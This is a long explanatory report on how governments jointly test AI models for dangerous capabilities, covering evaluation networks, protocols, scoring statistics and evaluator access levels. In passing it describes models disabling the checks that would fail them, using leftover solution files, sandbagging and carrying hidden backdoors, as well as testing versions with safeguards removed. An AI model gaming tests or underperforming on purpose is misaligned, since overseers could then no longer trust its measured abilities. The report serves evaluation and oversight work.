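# Shared methods and evaluator training for international testing of dangerous AI capabilities

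## What international evaluation regimes are and who runs them

Several governments now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or acting outside human control. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do the harmful thing, not whether it would do so unprompted. An evaluation regime is the set of standing rules, bodies and agreements under which governments run these tests and use the results. It is international to the extent that one country's results count in another.

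The reasons for making test results usable in other countries are mostly practical. Developers release the same model in many countries at once, but the people able to test it, and the unreleased versions most worth testing, are in very few places. A government that cannot use a foreign result has to repeat the testing or go without it.

### A test from the cyber domain

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a company's computers. They build a copy of a small office network, cut it off from the internet and put a file with a secret code on one of the servers. The model's task is to get in and return the code. They run the task 20 times and the model returns the code 6 times, so its score is 30%.

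A model is only the trained system that takes in text or images and produces more of the same. It cannot interact with a network on its own, so evaluators use a harness, which is software that gives the model tasks and tools and records what it does. The harness runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output and repeats the cycle, perhaps for hundreds of steps. A model working this way, with tools and without a person directing each step, is an agent. One widely used harness is Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is part of DSIT, the British science and technology department, whose annual report for 2025 to 2026 describes Inspect as "an international reference point for AI evaluations".

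The harness also saves a transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that if evaluators check only whether an agent booked a flight, the task looks solved even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. In the office network test, the evaluators might have accidentally left a password in a readable folder, and the model might have used it to get two of the six codes. The score would still be 30%, and only someone who read the transcripts would find out that it overstates the model's skill at breaking in.

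Scores also depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the level of ability that the test should measure. With a clumsy prompt and a tool that cuts off long outputs, the same model might return the code only twice in 20 runs. Both scores would be accurate, but a government worried about a skilled attacker needs the higher one. Similarly, a model that refuses every hacking request scores zero whatever its ability, so developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) confirms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A test of how a finished product behaves in ordinary use, however, should include the safeguards.

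### The Network and its members

Most of the government institutes that do this work belong to one association. It began with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at a summit in May 2024. Representatives of ten members then met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) on 21 November of that year. The members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had both signed the Seoul Statement, but the last place went to Kenya.

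In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the association the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here simply the Network), and the UK became its coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a tighter focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety", which the United States had removed from the title of its own institute six months earlier.

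Since then, the members have produced guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego discussions, records agreement that evaluators should set their objective before designing a test, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and state their uncertainty. The members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, how much testers should disclose about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system, with its filters and tools, rather than the model alone.

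They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document around the same time. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make two evaluations comparable, elicitation, and how to run and log tests. Further guidance, particularly on agents, is still to come. This gap is awkward because the office-network test above is an agent test, as are many of the evaluations that matter most for security. The members have also run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes carry out or score the same test to compare methods.

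The Network has no legal power. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model, order a member to run a test, or make one member accept another's result. Its founding statement describes the members as technical organisations, and any authority a member has comes from its own government.

China is the major AI state outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* remarked on its absence at the time, since China had attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. If China joined, it would have to decide whom to send. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, point out that China has no single specialised body for AI safety and divides oversight among its cyberspace administration, its industry and science ministries, its planning commission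 and other agencies. These agencies have wide powers over companies, but some lack technical capacity, and many of the best-qualified experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a model. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government yet receives from its own companies the information that such a channel would carry.

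### Agreements with developers, and laws

A network of institutes does not by itself get anyone access to a model. In the United States and the United Kingdom, access comes from voluntary agreements between an institute and a developer. The US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, renegotiating earlier partnerships. They provide for testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. NIST put the number of evaluations completed by then at more than 40, some of them on models that remained unreleased. DSIT reports access agreements with the major developers too, and more than 30 advanced models tested. (The two totals do not rank the institutes: one counts evaluations and the other counts models.)

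A voluntary agreement is weak because the developer can narrow it or leave. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight, but does not require them to notify a regulator.

The alternative is a law that gives an authority the right to test without the developer's consent. The European Union is the main example among the Network's members, since its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. An authority with this right still needs staff who can run a good test. An institute can also have excellent staff but no legal right to test, which is close to the UK institute's situation.

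### Budgets, mandates and independence

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with much the same role, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of late September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the new name does not change what the centre tests.

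Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly because sources count the money differently. Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. DSIT's spending plans give the UK institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. Lee and Hedlin put the British budget at nearly $90 million, which is six times $15 million. The Associated Press uses a ratio of eight, which matches £60 million (about $82 million at the same exchange rate) divided by $10 million.

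The UK's evaluation institute is better funded than its US counterpart, although US developers release far more models. US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Lee and Hedlin. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff and, according to Transformer, more than three times the staff of the US centre. As of July 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives would have established the US centre in law and given it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

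The mandates also differ. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of human control is not among the examples, though the wording leaves room for it. The centre also assesses the systems of adversary states, represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works to secure US dominance of international standards. A foreign regulator who receives a CAISSI result is therefore dealing with a body instructed to resist some of the ways the regulator might use it. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but it shares its findings with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer judges that it has more influence inside its government than the US centre.

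Independence is the harder question, at present mainly for the American centre. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the post has had no permanent holder since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The worry so far is about incentives, since the Associated Press describes no case of an altered result.

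The same article states that the centre has stopped publishing research, but the halt seems to cover only public reporting on American models, the results that other governments would most like to use. Transformer dates the halt to June 2026 and describes it as a stop on reports assessing models, though the centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. The centre has also continued to issue guidance on methods. On 24 November it opened for comment a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers experiments that measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task.

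### What one government needs before it relies on another's result

In the office network example, suppose that country A's institute reports the 30% score to country B. B can't access the model itself, but must decide whether to demand extra safeguards before hospitals may use the model. B can rely on A's result only if the test measured what B cares about, B knows the test conditions, the tester was competent and independent, and the two countries agree on what the result means.

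A's copied network had no security staff watching for intruders, whereas B's hospitals have them. A's score therefore doesn't show whether a model that gets into an unguarded network three times in ten would ever get into a guarded one. This is why the Network's members want evaluators to state their objective before they build anything. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers governments that receive such reports a structured way to compare two evaluations and see where they differ.

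Test conditions can change a score just as much. If A counts single attempts, the model scores 30%. If A lets the agent try five times and counts any success, and the attempts are independent, the same model has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once. B therefore needs to know the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the effort put into elicitation. A may have good reason to withhold some of this, since a full account of a hacking test can help a hacker. The Canadian institute, in a post that AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and ways to bypass the safeguards.

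Competent staff at A would have caught the misplaced password and discounted the two successes that came through it, which would lower the result from 6 in 20 to 4 in 20, or 20%. B cannot tell from the headline figure whether anyone checked for this. It also cannot tell whether A's institute would have been free to report bad news about a developer whose goodwill it needs for the next test, or about an industry that its own government wants to promote.

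A and B also need to agree on what the number means. A might treat 30% as a warning and B might treat it as a pass, unless they have settled on a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or government must take a specified action. The French institute advises evaluators to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step. Even a single government does not always link its tests to its decisions. When the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, the US centre had apparently tested the model concerned only days earlier, and Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what followed.

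## Defining what is tested and writing a common protocol

A protocol is the written procedure for a test. It specifies the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the tools and time the model gets, and how evaluators score the outcome. If countries A and B agree on a protocol before either runs the office-network test, B doesn't have to work out afterwards what A's 30% result meant.

### Existing guidance

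Two official documents from 2026 describe how to write a common protocol. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

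The second is *Best Practice*, the guidance for third-party evaluators that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. It still links to NIST's January draft, so the members built on provisional text. The US centre also shaped the discussions behind the guidance. NIST (2026) says the early consensus reflects many of the centre's efforts and that the centre will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

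That early consensus from the San Diego meeting has eight points. Four have already come up: set clear objectives, make methods repeatable, check the quality of results, and support their validity, which includes stating uncertainty. AISI lists four more. Evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its expected performance in ordinary use. They should report each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation used, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

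People outside the institutes have also sought agreement. By June 2026 the group Evals-Consensus had published guidance based on a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and signatories from several sectors support it. A Delphi process shows which practices experts will accept, but doesn't test whether those practices make results more accurate.

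### The decision, the route to harm and the construct

The protocol starts with the decision that the result will inform. The French institute, INESIA, wrote guidance for evaluators who can't test everything. According to AISI's summary, it advises them to name the decision and begin with light testing, which quickly shows whether there is a signal worth pursuing. Suppose B will demand extra safeguards if the model can break into more than one network in ten. A quick test on 30 small networks might settle the matter. If the model gets into 15 of them, its true success rate is very unlikely to be below a third, and B can stop testing and act. If it gets into four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%, and B needs the larger test.

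B next describes how the ability could lead to harm. Evaluators call this description a risk model. For B's hospitals, someone with modest skills might gain access to a hospital's copy of the AI model, get around its safeguards, use it to break into the records server, stay unnoticed for long enough to encrypt the records, and demand a ransom. The office-network test covers only the break-in. Writing out the whole chain shows B which other steps need evidence.

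The Network's members have not agreed that every evaluation needs a risk model. AISI reports the argument in favour, which is that a good risk model ties the test to a concrete scenario instead of an abstract ability. Others at the meeting pointed out that some evaluations, such as runs on public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk. That objection is fair for general benchmarks but much less convincing for dangerous-capability evaluations, because anyone who calls an ability dangerous already has in mind some way it could cause harm, and other countries can check that reasoning only if it is written down.

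In biology, a dangerous capability can come from using more than one model together. The security non-profit NTI (2026) describes a working group on biological evaluations whose scope includes general-purpose models, specialised biological models and the interactions between them. If one institute tests a chatbot and another tests a protein-design model, neither finds out what a person could do with a chatbot that operates the protein-design model. The group writes voluntary guidance and reporting conventions for use in several jurisdictions, but does not test or certify models itself.

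Evaluators derive the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure, from the route. The Network asks them to write a precise working definition in advance and to state what it excludes. "Cyber ability" is too vague, because A and B could test quite different things under that name. "Retrieving a marked file from a small office network with no security staff, without human help, within eight hours" is specific enough. This definition excludes stealth, which matters to B, and the evaluators should record that exclusion.

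This definition still combines several skills. A model that always gets into the first computer but never reaches the server would score zero, as would a model that never gets in at all. The Network recommends measuring such components separately, so A and B could record whether the model got into the first computer, whether it reached the server and whether it returned the code.

### Tasks and human baselines

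Most evaluators begin with a survey of existing tests. The Network recommends inspecting the individual tasks where possible and recording how each test relates to the construct. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice exam about network security shows knowledge, but a model may have that knowledge without being able to break into a network. The difficulty also has to suit the models, because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't show which are more capable. If the tasks were in a model's training data, its score will probably be too high, which is a reason to keep questions or answers private.

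Automation also affects which tasks evaluators choose. Software can instantly check whether a model has returned the right code, but it can't easily judge whether a guard would have noticed the intrusion, so evaluators who want quick results will tend to test for the code and leave out detection. The Network warns about this bias towards tasks that a machine can score, and asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits their objective.

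A score also needs a human baseline for comparison. A model that retrieves the code 30% of the time is well behind professional security testers if they succeed 90% of the time, but its score is alarming if they succeed only 10% of the time. The Network wants these baselines to be statistically sound, and small ones are not. If two of three professionals succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the professional success rate runs from about 21% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. The choice of participants should also follow from the risk model. B is worried about someone with modest skills, so it needs baselines from both such people and experts.

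### Should every model get the same prompts?

The biggest choice in a common protocol is how much to standardise. The Network treats scoring separately from how the model produces its answers. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should hold a prompt constant if they want to compare how it works on different models. To find out what each model can do, they need conditions in which that model performs well, and a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another.

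Suppose A and B run a hacking test on one model with two harnesses. The model scores 60% with a neutral harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. It scores 95% with a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The 60% figure is fairer for ranking models. But if A and B had agreed to act at 80%, they would act only if they used the adapted harness, even though the model is the same. An attacker has no reason to use a neutral harness, so the higher figure is usually the better guide for assessing misuse.

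The higher score is partly due to the harness. The developer's engineers designed those features, and an attacker might not have anything as good. Evaluators can investigate this as part of the route to harm. The adapted score counts if the people they are worried about could buy, copy or build such a harness.

A and B could also standardise the effort spent on each model instead of the prompts. Every model would get the same tuning budget, say 40 hours of staff time and a fixed sum for computing, and evaluators could adapt prompts and tools within it. They would also run each model in the neutral harness and report both scores. A large gap would be a sign that the neutral harness understates that model's capabilities. This approach is probably the best default for dangerous capabilities, although it costs more and equal hours don't guarantee equal results, because evaluators know some developers'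 models better than others.

Evaluators have to record whichever option they choose. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a lengthy investigation that traced inconsistent results to different harnesses. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures, and adds that an apparent lack of ability may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness.

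Several less visible settings belong in the elicitation rules too:

- Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises scores and costs, and the gain varies by subject.
- Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Even at temperature zero, outputs can vary for technical reasons on the provider's side.
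- The company that hosts the model. Hosts may compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, so A and B could test the same model by name and get different abilities. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.
- Safeguards, on or off, with the reason and a description of any attempt to get around them.

The safeguard setting needs particular thought for open-weight models because anyone can download and modify them. In a preprint summarised by AI Evaluation Digest, RAND researchers propose testing these models without the surrounding safeguards, checking how well the built-in safeguards withstand deliberate removal, and checking whether further training strengthens a dangerous ability. A protocol can reasonably require less testing for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

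### Exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets

Evaluators who are allowed to adapt their prompts can unintentionally overstate a model's ability. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 20% with every prompt. Some prompts will score higher than others by chance. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 31% on average. Evaluators who report that figure will overstate the model's success rate by about half.

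The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure on another. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets where possible. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks lets evaluators see how the model behaves and try things by hand. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, is for comparing prompts, tools and settings. The remaining 20 to 30% form the evaluation set, which evaluators don't look at during tuning and use only for the final score.

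For an international test, A and B would have to agree on the items and on which of them are for tuning prompts and which are held back for the final run. If A tunes its prompts on items that B holds back, and then sends B those prompts, B's score is contaminated because the prompts were tuned on the test items.

### How many items the test needs

Holding back so few items has a price. Suppose A and B want to tell a model that succeeds on 20% of items from one that succeeds on 30%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the items are independent and each model gets its own, the standard approximation for the number of items per model is:

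n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power. The second is the random variation in the two scores, and the divisor is the square of the difference the evaluators want to detect. The full collection needs about 970 items if the final run uses 30% of them, or about 1,450 if it uses 20%.

A paired design, in which both models attempt the same items, can lower n considerably. Items that both models solve or both fail don't help show which model is better, so only the items on which they differ add noise. The second bracket in the formula becomes the share of items that exactly one model solves, minus the square of the difference in success rates (0.1² = 0.01). Suppose both models solve 16% of the items, the weaker model alone solves another 4%, and the stronger model alone solves another 14%. The share is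 then 18%, the bracket is 0.17, and n falls to about 133.

| Design | Items in the final run | Collection needed if the final run uses 30% | Collection needed if it uses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each model | 290 per model | 970 per model | 1,450 per model |
| Same items, both models solve 16% | 133 | 440 | 670 |
| Same items, the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does | 71 | 240 | 350 |

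If the two models' successes are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of items the formula requires, and the final run again needs 290. Evaluators won't know the overlap in advance, but they can estimate it roughly with a small pilot. They also need each model's result on each item, because they can't calculate the overlap from two overall percentages. AI Evaluation Digest argues more generally that the field needs results released at this level of detail.

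The Network's advice describes its percentages, in a footnote, as only a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items in a set is usually what matters. Applied to 1,450 items, the percentages would put more than 1,000 in the tuning set, far more than most people need to choose a prompt. Evaluators who can tune on 100 items and need 290 for the final run can manage with about 400 in total.

Independence between test items is harder to secure. According to AI Evaluation Digest, researchers at Google DeepMind found about 740 near-duplicates in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 212 of them were exact copies. A duplicate adds little information, and if one copy is in the tuning set and the other in the evaluation set, the two sets are no longer separate. Deliberate variants of an item cause the same problems. If items come in families of five and results within a family have a correlation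 of 0.5, the test needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many items, or about 870 per model instead of 290.

Repeated attempts also cannot replace new items. A's 20 runs on one office network show how reliably the model gets into that network, but they are weak evidence about other networks. Even for that network, the 95% interval around the 30% success rate runs from roughly 15% to 52%. Few institutes could build 290 realistic networks, so most may have to settle for detecting larger differences. Using 36 networks per model is enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one. A protocol should state this limit before the test so that nobody later reads meaning into a ten-point gap.

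### Fixing the scoring

Scoring the office-network test is simple because the code is either right or wrong. Other tests require judgment, for example about whether a long set of laboratory instructions would work. Experts can judge this, but slowly, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that applies a written rubric.

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model with a true success rate of 20% will then score 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 27%. If A uses this judge and B uses careful experts, A will report 27% and B will report 20% for identical answers. They may then spend weeks looking for a difference in how they ran the model.

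If both countries used the same judge, they would agree, but both would report the same wrong figure of 27%. If their threshold is 25%, both would act on a model whose true score is below it. The Network therefore asks evaluators to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample. Evaluators can also use that sample to correct the result with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, they subtract the judge's average error on the sample from the score for the whole test, and report a wider margin of uncertainty because the sample is small.

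Agents are harder to score than written answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran four automatic scorers on the same 2,160 agent runs and compared the results with human labels. The scorers had access to different information, and each tended to err in a consistent direction, so they weren't interchangeable. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, but only if everyone knows which scorer produced the result. The researchers recommend defining what a scorer should measure and checking the scorer against an independent standard before using it.

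A model used as a judge may also favour models from its own family. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* recommends a judge from outside the family of the model under test, because language models tend to prefer their own output. One recent benchmark grades 22 models on how well they avoid acting like clingy companions. AI Evaluation Digest points out that its only judge was a Claude Opus model, and that Claude models came first in four of its nine categories. Those rankings may be right, but results from a single judge can't show whether they are. In an international test, two judges from different developers, plus a sample graded by humans, would be a sensible minimum.

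Evaluators then must combine several attempts into one result. The model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts has a success rate of 83% if one success in five is enough, but only 16% if it needs a majority. A criminal who can retry freely needs only one success, so the 83% is the better measure of that risk. A hospital that relies on a model to be right every day would care more about the 16%.

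The protocol should also state which successes count. Models sometimes find answers online, disable the checks that would fail them or use solution files that someone left in the test environment. A and B should decide before they see the scores whether getting in with the misplaced password counts as a break-in or a fault in the test, because otherwise each may choose the interpretation that suits it.

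### Which records to keep

Even a careful protocol is of little use to a second institute if the first keeps only the final percentage. The Network advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the model doing the tasks and any LLM judge scoring them. They should record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also label each run as debugging, tuning or final scoring, so that nobody mistakes an abandoned experiment for a result. Finally, they should note which prompts and settings they tried and rejected, and why, so that another institute can judge how hard they looked for the model's best performance.

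They can protect themselves further with preregistration, which means reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work on the model. A and B could each deposit a copy of the protocol with the other. They could still change the protocol later, but the changes would be visible.

Current practice falls far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, then examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the reports lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature. Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely compare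 two measurements. Where several organisations had used the same benchmark and scoring rule, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

These are public results, mostly for ordinary benchmarks, and government institutes may keep better records internally. But a government that receives only a public report, like Reuel and colleagues, often has no way to check whether the score is right.

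### What the Network's document leaves out

The Network's document covers only existing automated tests with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It excludes much of what governments worry about: agentic tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies, tests that need expert assessors, and tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists these exclusions. The Network's document also excludes open-world evaluations, building new tests, and interpreting results.

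The office-network test is therefore outside the document's scope, both because it involves an agent and because A built it from scratch. Many of the practices still apply to agents, as the Network acknowledges, but evaluators must also decide which tools the agent gets, how the harness manages its work over hundreds of steps, how to isolate the test environment, and how often the agent must succeed to count as reliable. For these decisions, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and to an example protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Until the members finish their own guidance on agents, two institutes can follow the Network's advice and still build different tests.

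Two other exclusions correspond to steps in the hospital scenario. The intruder has to get around the model's safeguards, and only a safeguard test shows how hard that is. The intruder also has modest skills, and a test of the model working alone doesn't show how much the model would help such a person. Evaluators need an uplift study to measure that, comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only internet search. The Network points to RAND for advice on designing these studies, and NIST's November draft also covers them.

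The document also doesn't help A and B decide what a score means. NIST's draft offers more help, because its third part covers analysis and reporting. But analysis can only establish how certain the 30% is and which conditions it applies to, so the governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Finally, hospitals would use a whole system with filters, tools and access to records, rather than a model alone. The Network's members have yet to agree on how to test such a system, but Singapore's institute has written initial guidance. According to AISI's summary, evaluators first identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment and assemble representative data. They then choose measures of both the outcome and how the system reached it, and combine fixed rules, LLM judges and human assessors to score the results. A and B could adopt these steps now, but they would have to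 agree on which system to test, because hospitals in A and B may use the same model with different filters and tools.

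## Agreeing access, security and information sharing before a test

Even after A and B agree on a protocol, they need a developer to give them access to a model, of a agreed kind and for an agreed number of days. They also need a test environment from which the model can't reach real systems, and an agreement about who will see the tasks, the transcripts and the result. These terms are easier to settle before the test, when nobody knows whether the result will embarrass the developer.

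### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the term concrete. Each level sets what kind of access evaluators get to the model, how much information they get about it and how long they have.

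At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators send the model prompts and read its replies, without seeing how it works inside. They still get more access than a paying customer. The developer supplies the model's written reasoning, versions saved at different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. They also receive the model's standing instructions, an outline of its training data, brief assurances about the developer's own tests and a description of the safeguards.

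This is enough for the office-network test. With the helpful-only version, A can tell whether the model failed to break in because it refused or because it lacked the skill. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so they may miss an ability that only an unusual prompt brings out. Charnock and colleagues add that this kind of access has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

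AL2 adds partial access to the model's workings. Evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and see how the safety filters respond to each prompt. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's ability. If A trains the model on a few hundred worked examples of break-ins and its score rises from 30% to 50%, then 50% is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a model that users can modify.

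Evaluators at AL2 also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. Suppose the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Log-probabilities show that figure directly, while evaluators without them would have to ask the question about 320 times to estimate it to within five percentage points. This saves work when the answers are short, but helps little when testing an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

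AL3 gives evaluators full access to the model's internals. They can watch and change the numbers the model computes as it works, train it towards their own goals, and examine the filters separately from the model. They also get the developer's full test reports and transcripts. This access may reveal abilities that prompts never bring out, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The evidence for these benefits comes from open models, since outside evaluators had not piloted such access on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote.

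| Level | What evaluators can find | Main security cost to the developer | When Charnock and colleagues think it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: query access, minimal information | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | A tester could misuse the helpful-only version | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
| AL2: partial access, substantial information | Abilities that emerge with further training, and specific gaps in the filters | Testers could work out design details, or leak ways around the safeguards | Large jumps in capability |
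| AL3: full access to internals, comprehensive information | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model | Releases that depend on the test result |

A government that wants to base a decision on a test result is in the situation described in the table's last row, but the access that developers give is closer to the first two rows. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly achievable already. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, each person can see only what their role requires, and a log can record which files they open. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work at the developer's premises.

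Other industries already use many of these safeguards, along with non-disclosure agreements. The comparison is weaker when the evaluator works for a foreign government, because a company may find a non-disclosure agreement hard to enforce against a state. The safeguards also take staff time, and the few people who know how to set them up are often busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest having one named contact at the developer and using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate from scratch each time.

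### How much time evaluators need

Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and that no developer appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run only the tests they already have. They can't build new ones or properly investigate a run that went wrong.

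Suppose A wants to test the model on 290 networks and allows eight hours for each, or 2,320 hours in total. With one week of access, A would have to run 14 networks at once, day and night. With four weeks, it could run four at once. It would also need time to tune prompts and read transcripts. Developers often limit how many requests a user can send, so A should get a large enough allowance in writing before it plans the test.

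More time also has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to support the evaluators for longer, and the release may be delayed. The developer may also keep changing the model during those four weeks, in which case B's hospitals will get a different version from the one A tested. A can ask for a short second test on the final version, and for continued access to the version it tested so that B can repeat the work later.

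Evaluators should negotiate time separately from the access level. AL1 and AL2 both specify at least 20 business days, even though Charnock and colleagues say AL1 evaluators have too little time to re-run tests or design their own. Some kinds of access can partly make up for a short test. Log-probabilities, for instance, reduce the number of samples needed. But access to many internal documents is of little use to a team with five days to read them.

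Unequal access also makes results hard to compare. If A tests at AL2 and B at AL1, and A reports the higher score, the difference may come entirely from the fine-tuning. Both should run the protocol once at the level they share, and A can report its AL2 result separately.

### How the UK institute lost access to new models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official then confirmed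 the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

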